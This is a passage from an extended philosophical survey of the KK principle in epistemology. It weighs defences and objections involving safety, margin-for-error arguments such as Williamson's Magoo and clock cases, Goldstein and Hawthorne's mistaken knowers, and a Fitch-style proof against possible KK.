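Finally, asking whether one knows something can sometimes destroy the knowledge. A lecturer knows that she will teach logic next year, which implies that she will not die in a traffic accident before then. But if she starts to think about traffic accidents, she may no longer feel entitled to say that she will be teaching. Similarly, when someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup asks himself whether he knows it, he may begin to wonder how good his memory for football is. He may then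 stop believing that Germany won, or at least stop relying on that belief. Some philosophers hold that thinking about possible errors changes what we mean by "know", and others that it raises the stakes, so that the belief no longer counts as knowledge. Das and Salow do not need to choose between these explanations, provided that the same one works for both cases.

Setting these cases aside leaves the principle that anyone who knows p, and is able to apply KNOW to the premise that p, is in a position to know that she knows p. Das and Salow do not define "able to apply", but they list three necessary conditions: she has the concepts, she can use her knowledge of p in inferences, and she would still know p if she considered whether she knew it. They say any further conditions should be the ones that a similarly restricted closure principle needs in order to be true.

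Without this comparison, the restriction could make the principle empty, because a defender could say of every apparent counterexample that the person was unable to apply KNOW. Suppose Nell knows Tom's address but distrusts her memory too much to believe that she knows it. She has the concepts, she can infer from the address that Tom lives near the bakery, and we can suppose that she still knows the address while she wonders whether she does. So either she is a counterexample, or her self-doubt makes her unable to apply KNOW. Das and Salow could plausibly say that she is unable, since we would say the same of someone too anxious to accept an obvious consequence of what he knew. The principle then covers only people who can conclude that they know something when the question comes up, which is considerably fewer than everyone who knows something.

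### Does knowing that one knows need further grounds?

McHugh defends positional KK without comparing it to closure. He asks what else someone who knows p would need in order to know that she knows it. A reliabilist may think she needs quite a lot. According to *The KK Principle*, which works with a simple form of reliabilism, knowing that I know something by perception involves knowing both that I believe it and that a reliable process produced the belief. By this standard, Ruth would need to know something about how reliable her memory is.

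McHugh answers that someone who knows p needs no grounds for believing that she knows it besides her grounds for believing p. He thinks knowing that one knows p is like knowing that one believes p in this respect. Suppose Ruth believes that Tom lives at 14 Mill Lane because she has visited him there. If we ask her how she knows that she knows his address, she will probably just mention the visits. McHugh does not rely on any general theory of knowledge, and he denies that his principle commits him to internalism.

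Reliabilists can agree with him, because their theory does not by itself imply that Ruth needs to know anything about reliability. According to *On a flawed argument against the KK principle*, one of the standard arguments from externalism to the failure of KK rests on an intensional fallacy, the mistake of swapping one description for another inside a phrase such as "knows that". A child can know that there is water in her glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it, although water is H₂O. Likewise, even if knowing p consists in having a true belief that comes from a reliable process, Ruth might know that she knows p without knowing anything about the process.

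McHugh's restriction to normal conditions can deal with the toddler, and perhaps with Nell, but like the phrase "able to apply KNOW", it risks making the principle trivial. That would happen if the normal conditions included being able to tell what one knows.

It is still not obvious why grounds for a claim about Tom should support a claim about Ruth. Gibbons (2018) offers an explanation in *Introspecting knowledge*, starting from the observation that we have no procedure for finding out that we know something. To find out whether the door is open, you look, but looking again won't tell you whether you know that it is open. On his account, Ruth's belief that she knows the address is justified simply by her knowing it, and her knowledge is the reason for which she holds that belief.

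Gibbons denies that this is an inference. A conclusion inferred from an unjustified belief is itself unjustified, yet someone can have an unjustified belief and know that she has it. He thinks that in introspection a mental state directly justifies the belief that one is in that state, so the same fact both justifies the belief and makes it true. By contrast, suppose a therapist convinces you that deep down you believe your mother is out to get you. Even if the therapist is right, your reason for accepting the diagnosis is your trust in the therapist, not the buried belief.

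Gibbons also sees that a guarantee of truth is not enough. Suppose someone concludes that arithmetic is incomplete because the sky is blue. Her conclusion must be true because it is a mathematical theorem, but she has no good reason to believe it. This is a problem for anyone who defends KNOW only by pointing out that those who follow it are never wrong.

In his view, the inference about the sky lacks a connection between the questions. Whether p is true and whether one knows p are connected questions, because any reason to think that one is not in a position to know p is also a reason to stop believing p. For example, if you learn that half of the apparent barns in the neighbourhood are only façades, you should doubt that you know you are looking at a barn and also stop believing that you are. A reasonable person who considers both questions therefore answers them together, without first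 having to accept a rule that links them.

This explains why it would be unreasonable for Ruth to believe both that Tom lives at 14 Mill Lane and that she does not know it. It is less clear that this gives her a reason to believe she does know it, since she could have no view on the matter. Gibbons thinks that if someone cannot get from knowing something to knowing that she knows it, her rationality has usually failed in some way. But he calls this a strong presumption about ordinary cases, not a guarantee, and he rejects occurrent KK outright because of the regress. So his account better supports a principle with a normal-conditions clause, like McHugh's, than one without exceptions.

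Another worry is that people often mistake false beliefs for knowledge. Gibbons replies that we confuse mental states of every kind. People mistake boredom for hunger, for instance, and nobody infers that we never know when we are hungry. He is right that a mistake in one case does not by itself rule out knowledge in another. But it may rule it out if the person who does know could easily have made the same mistake.

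### The safety objection

In *Kumārila and knows-knows*, Immerman defends a version of positional KK but reports that almost all contemporary analytic epistemologists think such principles are false. One of the main reasons is that many of them think knowledge requires safety. In McHugh's *Self-Knowledge in Consciousness* (2008), a judgement is safe if one could not easily have come to make it in the same way and been wrong.

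Ruth's belief about the address can be safe while her belief that she knows it is not. Suppose she last wrote to Tom a year ago and remembers the number just well enough to know it, so she could not easily have got it wrong. But she could easily have written a month earlier, and then her memory would have been a little weaker. She would still have remembered the right number, but she could easily have confused 14 with 41, so she would not have known it.

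If she had written a month earlier and asked herself whether she knew the address, she would have reasoned as she does now. She would have thought that Tom lives at 14 Mill Lane and concluded that she knew it, and she would have been wrong. So she could easily have believed falsely that she knew the address. If this makes her actual belief that she knows it unsafe, and knowledge requires safety, then she does not know that she knows the address and is apparently not in a position to know that she does. Williamson's case of a man who judges the heights of trees has the same structure.

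The table above shows where the comparison with closure fails. OR never leads from a true belief to a false one, so if Ruth could not easily be wrong about p, she could not easily be wrong about anything she infers from p by OR. KNOW, however, leads to a false belief whenever the premise is true but the person does not know it.

Gibbons argues that a belief that one knows p is roughly as safe as the knowledge that p. The easiest way to be wrong about whether one knows p is for p to be false, and if one knows p, there are no nearby cases in which one believes p and it is false. This is true, but it doesn't help Ruth, because Tom still lives at 14 Mill Lane in the case that threatens her belief that she knows.

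### Das and Salow on forming a belief in the same way

Das and Salow reply that Ruth would not have formed her belief in the same way if her memory had been weaker. A belief is safe if one could not easily have held it falsely on the same basis, so other ways of forming it do not count. For example, when someone hears the doorbell and concludes there is a visitor, it does not matter that a confused housemate might easily have told her so when nobody was there. Whether Ruth's belief is safe therefore depends on what we take its basis to be.

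Her belief is safe if its basis is that she followed KNOW. One can follow KNOW only from knowledge, so with a weaker memory she would merely have tried to follow it, and her mistaken belief would have had a different basis. Her belief is unsafe if its basis is that she tried to follow KNOW, since she would have tried with the weaker memory too.

Das and Salow argue that we should specify the basis in the same way for every rule of inference, and that "trying to follow" gives the wrong result for OR. A woman sees a sheep in a field and so knows there is one. The sheep had nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have believed this falsehood. Now she infers that there is a sheep or a cow in the field. This follows obviously from something she knows, so she should count as knowing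 it. But if the basis of her conclusion is only that she tried to follow OR, she could easily have drawn the same conclusion on the same basis when it was false, by inferring it from the false report.

An opponent of KK can do better by saying that the basis also includes the source of the premise. The woman tried to follow OR from a belief that she got by sight. The false report is irrelevant because a belief she got from it would not have come from sight, so closure survives. Ruth tried to follow KNOW from a belief that she got from memory, and she would have done the same if her memory had been weaker. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and positional KK fails.

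Das and Salow object to this option because they think that the basis of a belief that amounts to knowledge should help to explain why the belief is true. Safety, after all, is supposed to exclude beliefs that are true by coincidence. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin, its exact starting point is a poor explanation of why it ended up there, because it would have done so from almost anywhere. Similarly, the woman's conclusion is true because she deduced it from something she knew, and it makes no difference that she knew it by sight. A list of every way she could have known it would be no better, because each item would need a separate explanation.

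This is the least secure step in the argument. An explanation with unnecessary detail is still an explanation, and if we know where the ball started, its arrival at the bottom is not a coincidence. Someone seems to have explained well enough why the woman's conclusion is true if they say that she saw the sheep, that her eyes are reliable, and that her conclusion follows from what she saw.

Das and Salow have a more modest fallback. Even if we should not specify the basis in the same way for every rule, they say, the objection works only if the basis of Ruth's belief is not that she followed KNOW, and its supporters have yet to show this. Supporters may reply that Ruth would obviously have reasoned in the same way with a weaker memory. Das and Salow answer that, as deduction shows, whether two people reason in the same way can depend on whether they know their premises. But the sheep example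 shows this only if we have already ruled out including the premise's source in the basis.

Their reply also makes safety very easy to achieve. Ordinarily one has to be reliable to have a safe belief, whereas on their view anyone who follows KNOW has one automatically. They accept that this may seem fishy, but answer that we can base beliefs about our mental states on those states themselves, which makes error impossible. That is convincing for the belief that one believes something. For the belief that one knows something, it would require Ruth to base her belief that she knows the address on her knowledge of it and not merely on her believing it, which is close to what Gibbons holds. Many philosophers would say that only her believing it affects her reasoning, since she would have reasoned in the same way without the knowledge.

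Even if Das and Salow are right about safety, that is not enough to establish positional KK. They acknowledge that they have not shown that a safe belief that one knows is knowledge, but they have removed what they consider the main reason to deny it.

### McHugh on being in a position to know

McHugh's reply does not need a theory of bases. According to Das and Salow, he grants that safety may be necessary for knowledge, and that someone may know p but be unable to form a safe belief that she knows it. He argues that she is still in a position to know that she knows p, in an interesting sense that does not require being able to form a belief that would be knowledge.

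There may well be such a sense. Ruth has all the grounds McHugh thinks she needs, and she is perfectly reasonable to conclude that she knows the address. As we saw, some philosophers count John as in an epistemic position to know that his son is guilty, although he cannot believe it.

But John's only trouble is that he cannot form the belief, whereas Ruth can form hers and it would still not be knowledge. So on the simple counterfactual account she is not in a position to know that she knows the address, and on Kearl and Willard-Kyle's account she is in that position only if we do not hold fixed how well she remembers it. She also fails Williamson's test, because she could do everything she is in a position to do to decide whether she knows the address and still not know whether she does. An opponent of KK could accept everything McHugh says about her and disagree only about whether to call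 this "being in a position to know".

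## Do the objections to the KK principle also defeat the weaker versions?

The best-known argument against KK, from Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits*, is about Mr Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree. In San's version the tree is 100 inches tall. Magoo sees well enough to know that it is not 102 inches tall, but he can't tell a tree from one that is an inch taller. So if the tree is 101 inches tall, then for all he knows it is 102. It follows that if he knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, it is not 101 inches tall either. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring heights. This is the margin-for-error principle, and Magoo knows that it is true of him because he knows the limits of his eyesight.

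If occurrent KK is true, he can use this modest self-knowledge to reach an absurd conclusion:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall.
2. By occurrent KK, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if he knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, then it is not 101 inches tall.
4. From steps 2 and 3, he knows that it is not 101 inches tall.
5. By the same reasoning, starting from step 4, he knows that it is not 100 inches tall.

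But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Denying step 1 would soon commit us to denying that Magoo learns anything by looking, because the argument also works starting from 110 or 200 inches, with more steps. We can hardly deny that he knows his eyesight is imperfect. Williamson concludes that KK is false.

*Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) disputes the key premise, arguing that it is ambiguous and, properly stated, does not support the argument. One could develop this complaint by saying that the margin limits only what Magoo can learn by looking. Since he reached step 4 partly by reasoning, he cannot apply the principle again, and the argument does not reach step 5. But it would be strange if Magoo could learn more about a tree's height by reflecting on how badly he sees it.

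### Thinking harder does not help

At step 2, positional KK implies only that Magoo is in a position to know that he knows the tree is not 102 inches tall, and he may never have thought about whether he knows this. But we can suppose that, like Dorst's Kim, he knows everything he is in a position to know. Positional KK and positional iteration then each take the argument from step 1 to step 5, just as occurrent KK did.

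The underlying reason, which Williamson gives in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, is that someone who cannot discriminate between two things by looking neither knows the difference in that way nor is in a position to. Magoo will not see the tree any better however long he thinks, and his problem isn't laziness or lack of the concept of knowledge. At most, he is in a position to know that he knows in McHugh's generous sense of "in a position to know".

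Another version of Williamson's argument directly concerns being in a position to know. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to know that it does. Positional KK is the claim that knowing something is luminous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument using feeling cold, which seems much more likely than knowing to be luminous. A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she considers how cold she feels, so she always knows everything she is in a position to know about it. She notices no change over a millisecond. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, since otherwise her belief could too easily have been false. If feeling cold were luminous, she would know that she felt cold whenever she did. It would follow, one millisecond at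 a time, that she still felt cold at noon. People also gain and lose knowledge gradually, for instance as they forget an address, so the same argument applies to knowing.

Weatherson and Conee reply that feeling cold may be the same state as believing that one feels cold, in which case the belief could not easily have been false. Both admit that this doesn't help KK, because people can believe that they know something when they don't. Neta and Rohrbaugh deny that knowledge requires safety. In their example, someone is drinking a glass of water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have poisoned the water with something that has no taste, smell or colour. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong. The example gives us good reason to doubt that knowledge always requires safety, but much weaker reason to think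 that Magoo can tell 101 inches from 102.

### A clock with one hand

A defender of KK could object that the tree example is too simple. Real observers are better at judging some heights than others, for instance, and are unsure how good their eyesight is. Perhaps KK would hold in a more realistic model.

Williamson answers with a more general argument about a round, unmarked clock face with a single hand. Suppose that the hand points straight up. An observer some distance away can see that it is not pointing straight down. But she cannot tell her situation from one that differs only in that the hand, and the way it looks to her, have turned by one degree. Since a circle has no special points, in that situation she could not rule out a further turn of one degree, and so on. After 180 such steps the hand points straight down. If being unable to rule out a situation were transitive, she could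 not rule out, in the original situation, that the hand points straight down. But she can, so the relation is not transitive. KK requires it to be, so KK fails.

The argument still works if she is better at judging some positions than others and is unsure how well she sees, provided that for each situation in the model there are others that differ from it only by a rotation. Anyone who rejects it has to say either that she learns nothing by looking or that she can detect any rotation, however small.

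Williamson uses the clock to test two defences of KK. Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker hold that an observer knows something about the clock because, when conditions are normal, her internal state carries information about it. Suppose that whenever conditions are normal and she is in a certain state, the hand is in the upper half of the dial. Then in all those cases she also knows that the hand is there. Her state therefore carries the information that she knows this, which puts her in a position to know that she knows it.

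Williamson objects that this argument falsely assumes that whatever is normal is normally normal. When it had only just become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. The view also implies that the observer's state always carries the information that she is in exactly that state. Because the clock is symmetrical, either her state is the same wherever the hand points, so she learns nothing by looking, or it changes with every rotation, however tiny. If it changes, it carries perfectly precise information about itself, but she may not be able to use that information, just as we need a cuff to measure our blood pressure even though our bodies carry exact information about it.

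Williamson's objection to Das and Salow is similar. Their reply to the safety objection counts only errors made on the same basis, and having the same basis is transitive. So if turning the hand by one degree does not change the basis of the observer's belief, turning it by 180 degrees does not change it either, and we have to count errors she would make if the hand were on the opposite side of the dial. If one degree does change the basis, we have to ignore errors she could very easily have made. Williamson suggests asking instead whether she could easily have been wrong on a similar basis. But similarity isn't transitive, and their defence of positional KK needs transitivity. Das and Salow could insist that believing something because one knows it is never similar to believing it without quite knowing it. But one can pass from knowing to not knowing in steps as small as one likes, and it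 is hard to believe that a single such step makes the bases dissimilar.

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, raise a different worry about models of this kind. Suppose the clock has sixty positions, the hand is at 20, and the observer's margin of error is always five positions either way. She knows only that the hand is somewhere from 15 to 25. She should also be able to know of several positions, say 19 and 20, that she cannot rule them out. But in the model she does not know this about 19, because for all she knows the hand is at 25, and if it were there she could rule out everything below 20. Dutant and Rosenkranz think this is too strict, and that it makes the models suspect when philosophers use them against other kinds of higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows.

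They prefer models in which the margin widens as the hand gets further from where it seems to be. If the hand seems to be at 20 and is there, the observer knows that it is from 15 to 25. If it is really at 25, her eyesight is worse than she thought, and she knows only that it is from 10 to 30. She can now know that she cannot rule out 19, because she could not rule it out from anywhere between 15 and 25. The simplest models may well exaggerate how little we know about our own knowledge, but KK fails even when the margin widens in this way. When the hand is at 20, she knows that it is not at 28. But for all she knows it is at 25, and if it were, she would not know that it was not at 28.

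### Could Magoo have known that he knows?

Possible KK seems easy to defend against the simple tree argument. Magoo could have had perfect eyesight, and then he could have known, and known that he knew, that the tree was not 102 inches tall. San builds a model in which possible KK holds and occurrent KK fails, which confirms that the argument does not refute possible KK.

The model starts with a row of worlds, one for each height of the tree, and in each world Magoo cannot rule out the neighbouring ones. San then attaches an endless chain of further worlds to each world in the row. In the 100-inch world, Magoo cannot rule out any world in the attached chain, so whatever he knows there is true throughout the chain. If we start at the first world in the chain and keep moving to worlds he cannot rule out, we never leave the chain. So in that first world he knows everything he knows in the 100-inch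 world, and knows that he knows it. This makes possible KK true. Occurrent KK fails if the tree is never 102 inches tall in the chain. In the 100-inch world he then knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, but he cannot rule out the 101-inch world, in which he would not know this.

This requires something odd of Magoo. As San points out, somewhere in the chain his eyesight has to be better than the margin-for-error principle allows. Magoo cannot rule out any world in the chain, so he must be unable to tell that his eyesight isn't actually that good. This is a stronger requirement than that he could have had better eyesight. It follows from applying Possible KK to the conjunction of everything Magoo knows. The principle implies that there is a possible world in which he knows that he knows all of it. All of it is then true in that world, so he cannot rule that world out.

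San's stronger argument assumes that Magoo does know about his limits, knows that he knows about them, and so on through a hundred levels. This time the margin must work downwards, so that if the tree is 100 inches tall, then for all Magoo knows it is 99.

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall and that, for all he knows, it is 100 inches tall.
2. If for all he knows it is 100 inches tall, then for all he knows, for all he knows it is 99. Each further inch down adds another "for all he knows", and by the time we reach 1 inch there are a hundred of them. This means that he does not 100-know that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
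3. Since Magoo knows about his margin through a hundred levels, he knows that the inference in step 2 is correct. So he knows this conjunction: the tree is not 1 inch tall, and he does not 100-know that it is not.
4. Each use of possible KK adds one level of knowledge in some further possible situation. After 99 uses, there is a possible situation in which he 100-knows the conjunction.
5. In that situation he 100-knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, because that is the first half of the conjunction. But he also knows the second half, which must therefore be true, so he does not 100-know it. This is a contradiction.

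San also proves that possible KK implies occurrent KK if we add a parallel principle about ignorance. The argument above does not need that principle, but it does need the first step, and Dutant and Rosenkranz would say that there are often particular values that people know they cannot rule out.

The premise about a hundred levels is more doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if someone keeps asking whether we know something, whether we know that we know it, and so on, each question raises the standard, and at some point we should stop saying yes. San notes that the argument needs only enough levels for the case at hand, which can be far fewer than a hundred. Suppose Magoo knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, and for all he knows it is 100. Then three levels are enough, since 102 is only two inches more than 100.

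A defender of possible KK can reply that Magoo's higher-order knowledge of his margin for error is merely possible. Magoo knows that his eyesight is limited, but he doesn't know that he knows that he knows it, although he could.

This reply doesn't go far enough, because possible KK also applies to conjunctions. Suppose Magoo knows, with no further levels of knowledge, that he cannot distinguish heights an inch apart. Suppose he also knows that the tree is at least 1 inch and at most 101 inches tall. Then he presumably knows the conjunction of the two. By repeated uses of possible KK, there is a possible situation in which he knows this conjunction through as many levels as we like. But the original tree argument applies in that situation. He could conclude that the tree was not 101 inches tall, then not 100, and so on until no height was left. So there is no such situation, though perhaps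 he could have known either conjunct alone through that many levels.

The defender must either deny that Magoo can put the two things together or say that he lacks even first-order knowledge that he cannot tell heights an inch apart. The second option holds in San's enriched model, but it is very hard to believe. Magoo only has to know that his margin is at least an inch, not its exact size, and most people know that much about how they see distant trees.

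### People who are wrong about knowledge

Unlike Magoo, whose problem is his eyesight, the characters that Goldstein and Hawthorne describe can see perfectly well but are unsure or mistaken about what knowledge is. Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands but does not 100-know it. He says only what he believes, and he never believes anything he knows to be false. If occurrent KK were true, he would know that he 100-knows he has hands, since he knows that he has them. He would then believe something he knows to be false. So Dudley's sincere denial of occurrent KK is enough to make it false.

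The objection works even if the person doesn't deny that he 100-knows he has hands. Agnostic Agnes always answers a question when she knows the answer, but when asked whether she 100-knows that she has hands, she says nothing because she is unsure. A defender of KK can respond that Dudley and Agnes do not know they have hands. Goldstein and Hawthorne admit that this response is consistent, but it would mean that anyone who disagrees with KK in this way knows nothing at all.

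Dudley is not a counterexample to any of the weaker principles. According to positional KK, he is in a position to know that he knows he has hands. According to positional iteration, he is also in a position to know that he is in that position, and so on through a hundred levels. But neither principle implies that he has any beliefs about what he knows or is in a position to know, so he can deny that he 100-knows that he has hands without denying anything he knows.

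The case against positional iteration therefore needs someone whose doubts are reasonable. Justified Justine has read brilliant papers against KK and has good evidence that positions to know do not iterate a hundred times. She is justified in believing that she is not in a "100-position" to know that she has hands. Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that if someone is justified in believing something, she is not in a position to know that it is false. If Justine came to believe that she was in a 100-position without any change in her evidence, her belief would go against that evidence and would not be knowledge. Yet positional iteration implies that she is in a position to know that she is in a 100-position.

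Another of their examples has only two levels. A man has seen 30 black ravens, which we may suppose is enough for him to know that all ravens are black, but he wrongly thinks that it takes 40. He is in a position to know that all ravens are black, but his false theory of inductive knowledge keeps him from being in a position to know that he is in that position. This example is easier to accept than the case of Justine, since we don't have to judge what someone could know a hundred levels up.

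Positional KK is about people who already have the knowledge, so it needs a different counterexample. Suppose that believing something requires 0.7 confidence, but a man thinks it requires 0.9. He is 0.7 confident that he has hands, so he believes it, and Goldstein and Hawthorne say he also knows it. But he thinks that he doesn't believe it. They compare him to someone who is six feet tall, and therefore tall, but who thinks that only people who are at least six foot one are tall. That person isn't in a position to know that he is tall, and likewise the man isn't in a position to know that he knows he has hands.

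The objection doesn't depend on the peculiar details of the hands case. Many philosophers would deny that belief is a matter of passing a threshold, or that someone so unsure whether he has hands could know that he has them. But suppose a woman remembers a friend's address and has become convinced, for good reasons, that nobody knows an address without remembering where she learned it. She doesn't remember where she learned this one. If her theory is false, she may know the address while having good reason to believe that she doesn't.

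Das and Salow might say that, whatever her theory, she can still reason from the address to the conclusion that she knows it. Goldstein and Hawthorne consider such a principle, on which anyone who knows p, and comes to believe by competent reflection that she knows it, knows that she knows it. They compare such reflection with deduction. Fred knows that the animal he is looking at is a zebra, but he accepts a theory on which he cannot know that it is not a cleverly disguised mule. If he deduces on a whim that it is not a disguised mule, they think that he comes to know this in spite of his theory. But if the man who thinks his confidence is too low for belief concludes on a whim that he knows he has hands, they think that he does not know that he knows it.

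If they are right, the comparison between KK and deduction fails in the kind of case where positional KK most depends on it. But it's not obvious that they are. Fred and the other man have each drawn a correct conclusion that his own theory forbids, and someone who thinks Fred's conclusion is knowledge could reasonably think the other man's is too. Das and Salow could also exempt people with such theories from positional KK, as they could exempt Nell, who distrusts her memory.

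None of these cases is a problem for possible KK, at least if remote possibilities count. Justine might never have read the papers, and the man with the ravens might have had a better theory of induction.

### Can the defenders explain these people away?

"In a position to know" is a technical phrase, so a defender of positional iteration can stipulate a meaning on which Justine's evidence does not matter. Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a reasonable way to do so. In their example, a professor tells Sam, a logic student, that a very long sentence is a contradiction. The sentence is in fact a logical truth, and Sam could prove it in ten minutes. On what they call the conservative conception, we hold Sam's present evidence fixed, so he is not in a position to know that the sentence is true. On the liberal conception, we let him reason first, and he is in a position to know it because the proof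 would outweigh what the professor said.

The liberal conception undermines the assumption that nobody is in a position to know something she is justified in disbelieving. It is less clear that this conception helps with Justine's case. Sam has a proof within reach, whereas Justine would have to find a mistake in a series of brilliant papers, and she might not be able to. Goldstein and Hawthorne mainly respond to such stipulations by arguing that a principle that survives this way no longer explains what made KK attractive.

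Goldstein and Hawthorne give the same answer to those who hold that knowledge has little to do with evidence. On some reliabilist views, people can know things that they have evidence against, so Justine's reading would not stop her from knowing. But Goldstein and Hawthorne add that if she suddenly came to believe that she was in a 100-position, she would be guessing, and guessing isn't reliable. A reliabilist who wants to save positional iteration therefore has to describe a reliable way for her to form the belief. Goldstein and Hawthorne's own objection doesn't depend on externalism. Externalists usually point out that someone may not know whether her belief comes from a reliable process, whereas this objection is that Justine and the others may not know whether knowledge requires a reliable process.

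Another reply is that Dudley is only confused about a word. On this view, he knows that he 100-knows he has hands, but he has a false theory of what "know" means, so he rejects the sentence "I 100-know that I have hands". Goldstein and Hawthorne answer with a comparison to love. Agnes wishes her friend Boris well but does not enjoy his company, and she is unsure whether loving someone requires both. It would be bizarre to say that she knows she loves Boris and is merely unsure about the word "love".

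Greco (2015) gives a more ambitious reply in *Iteration and Fragmentation*. On his view, as Goldstein and Hawthorne present it, a person's mind consists of fragments, each with its own consistent set of beliefs, and different situations activate different fragments. KK holds within each fragment. Dudley has one fragment for philosophy seminars and another for everyday life. In everyday life he knows, and 100-knows, that he has hands. In the seminar he believes that he does not 100-know it. His inconsistency is no different from that of the many people who believe one thing at work and another at home.

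This would work if Dudley forgot about his hands when he started doing philosophy. But Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine Tim, who argues in the seminar that he does not 100-know any empirical truth, and gives the fact that he has hands as an example of something he knows but does not 100-know. If Tim knows that he has hands relative to his seminar fragment, and KK holds within that fragment, then he also 100-knows it. Greco would have to say that, relative to this fragment, Tim knows no empirical truths while he is arguing. A contextualist who says that Tim's remarks raise the standard for "knowing" has the same difficulty, because the sentence in which Tim says he knows he has hands would then make that claim false.

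In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects to the whole approach, arguing that philosophers who appeal to fragments in this way are usually not picking out anything psychological. If so, saying that Dudley has two fragments only redescribes the fact that he says different things in different places. Even if minds do have fragments, they would not defend positional iteration against Justine's case, because she can be aware of her hands and of her evidence against iteration at the same time, in the same seminar.

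## What does logic show about the possibility of knowing what one knows?

San's margin-for-error argument against possible KK depends on how much Magoo knows about his eyesight. Other objections to the principle depend on far fewer facts about the knower. They adapt a short proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known.

Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, and scholars didn't discover until 2005 that the referee was Alonzo Church. Many philosophers see the Church–Fitch proof as a threat to anti-realists such as Michael Dummett, who thought that we could in principle verify any truth.

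### An unknowable truth

Suppose an oak had an even number of leaves one morning in 1600, and nobody ever knows this because nobody counted them.

1. Assume that for every truth, it is possible that someone knows it at some time.
2. It is true that the number of leaves was even and that nobody ever knows that it was.
3. By step 1, it is possible that someone knows this whole conjunction.
4. Anyone who knew it would know each half. She would know that the number was even, and she would also know that nobody ever knows that it was.
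5. Since knowledge is factive, it would then be true that nobody ever knows that the number was even.
6. But she knows that it was even, which is a contradiction. So nobody could know the conjunction.
7. Steps 3 and 6 conflict. So if the assumption in step 1 is correct, there are no truths like the one about the leaves, and someone at some time knows every truth.

If every truth can be known (p → ◇Kp for every p), then every truth is in fact known by someone at some time (p → Kp for every p). Since there are obviously truths that nobody will ever know, it is natural to conclude that some truths are unknowable.

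Besides factivity, the proof assumes that whoever knows a conjunction knows each half, that whatever logic can prove is necessary, and that what is necessarily false is not possible. Robert Nozick denied the assumption about conjunctions, but Williamson and Mark Jago have found versions of the proof that do without it. Intuitionists, who do not accept the inference from "not not p" to p, can reject the last step. They still have to accept that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known, and it is debatable how much of an improvement this is. These objections matter little for KK, because the argument about KK uses only the middle of the proof, the part that Heylen applied to his uncounted books.

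### What possible KK implies by itself

Possible KK is much weaker than the claim that every truth is knowable because, as San points out, it applies only to truths about what one knows. The oak is not a counterexample, because nobody knows how many leaves there were. To get a contradiction, we need someone who knows a conjunction of the form "p, and she does not know that she knows p".

Suppose that Jean knows p, and that she also knows that she does not know that she knows p.

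1. Jean knows this conjunction: p, and she does not know that she knows p.
2. By possible KK, there is a possible situation in which she knows that she knows the conjunction.
3. In that situation she knows that she knows each half of it.
4. So she knows that she knows p, from the first half.
5. But she also knows the second half, so it is true, and she does not know that she knows p. This is a contradiction.

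If possible KK is true, nobody is in the position we supposed Jean to be in. Anyone who knows that she does not know that she knows p does not know p (K¬KKp → ¬Kp). In *Fragile Knowledge*, Goldstein (2022) calls this principle Fragility, because it implies that someone who discovers that she lacks second-order knowledge of p no longer knows p. Fragility is equivalent to possible KK with "possible" read as "for all one knows". Reading "possible" more broadly, for example to include very remote circumstances, does not make possible KK any safer, because it still implies Fragility.

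Liu (2020), in *(Un)knowability and knowledge iteration*, rejects possible KK because of a result of this kind. The Oxford thesis *Iteration and Preservation*, which presents a variant of Liu's argument, shows that the argument works even if Jean hasn't put together the two things she knows, as long as she could know them together. The argument also assumes that possible KK holds in merely possible situations as well as the actual one, but anyone who defends it as a principle about knowledge presumably accepts this.

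### Could anyone be in Jean's position?

No one can know, of a particular fact, that she now knows it but does not know that she knows it. This follows from the same assumptions about knowledge as steps 4 to 6 of the Church–Fitch proof, whether or not possible KK is true. Jean, whom Goldstein borrows from an old example of Colin Radford's, studied English history at school and has forgotten the course but not its content. Asked when Elizabeth I died, she says 1603, and she gets other dates right just as reliably, though she thinks she is guessing. Suppose that a teacher who understands all this tells her, "You know when Elizabeth died, but you don't know that you know it." This is true when the teacher says it. But if Jean comes to know what she has heard, she knows that she knows the date, and the second half of the teacher's sentence is no longer true.

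Suppose instead that the teacher, whom Jean has every reason to trust, tells her only that she does not know that she knows the date. Jean can accept this without learning whether she knows the date. If she knows what the teacher told her and still knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, possible KK is false.

Jean may not need the teacher. She can tell that she does not believe that she knows the date. If she also knows that knowledge requires belief, she can work out that she does not know that she knows the date. *Iteration and Preservation* applies this reasoning to Radford's example and to a sceptic who thinks that nobody knows anything but in fact knows that she has hands.

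Goldstein thinks that Jean's position is unstable. When she learns that she lacks second-order knowledge, she learns that something is wrong with her grasp of the date. This undermines her knowledge of the date, unless it leads her to realise that she knew it all along. Before then, she may believe that she does not know that she knows the date, but this belief is not knowledge. This is somewhat plausible, since she might well have inferred that she lacks second-order knowledge from the false belief that she doesn't know the date.

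But Jean could instead infer it from her true belief that she does not believe she knows the date. Goldstein accepts that Fragility prevents her from knowing even this about herself, which is hard to believe because people can normally tell such things. It is also unclear why the teacher's remark should destroy her knowledge of the date, since the example supposes that she already knew it while convinced that she was guessing. The best way to resist the example is probably to say, as Keith Lehrer did, that someone so unsure of the date never knew it.

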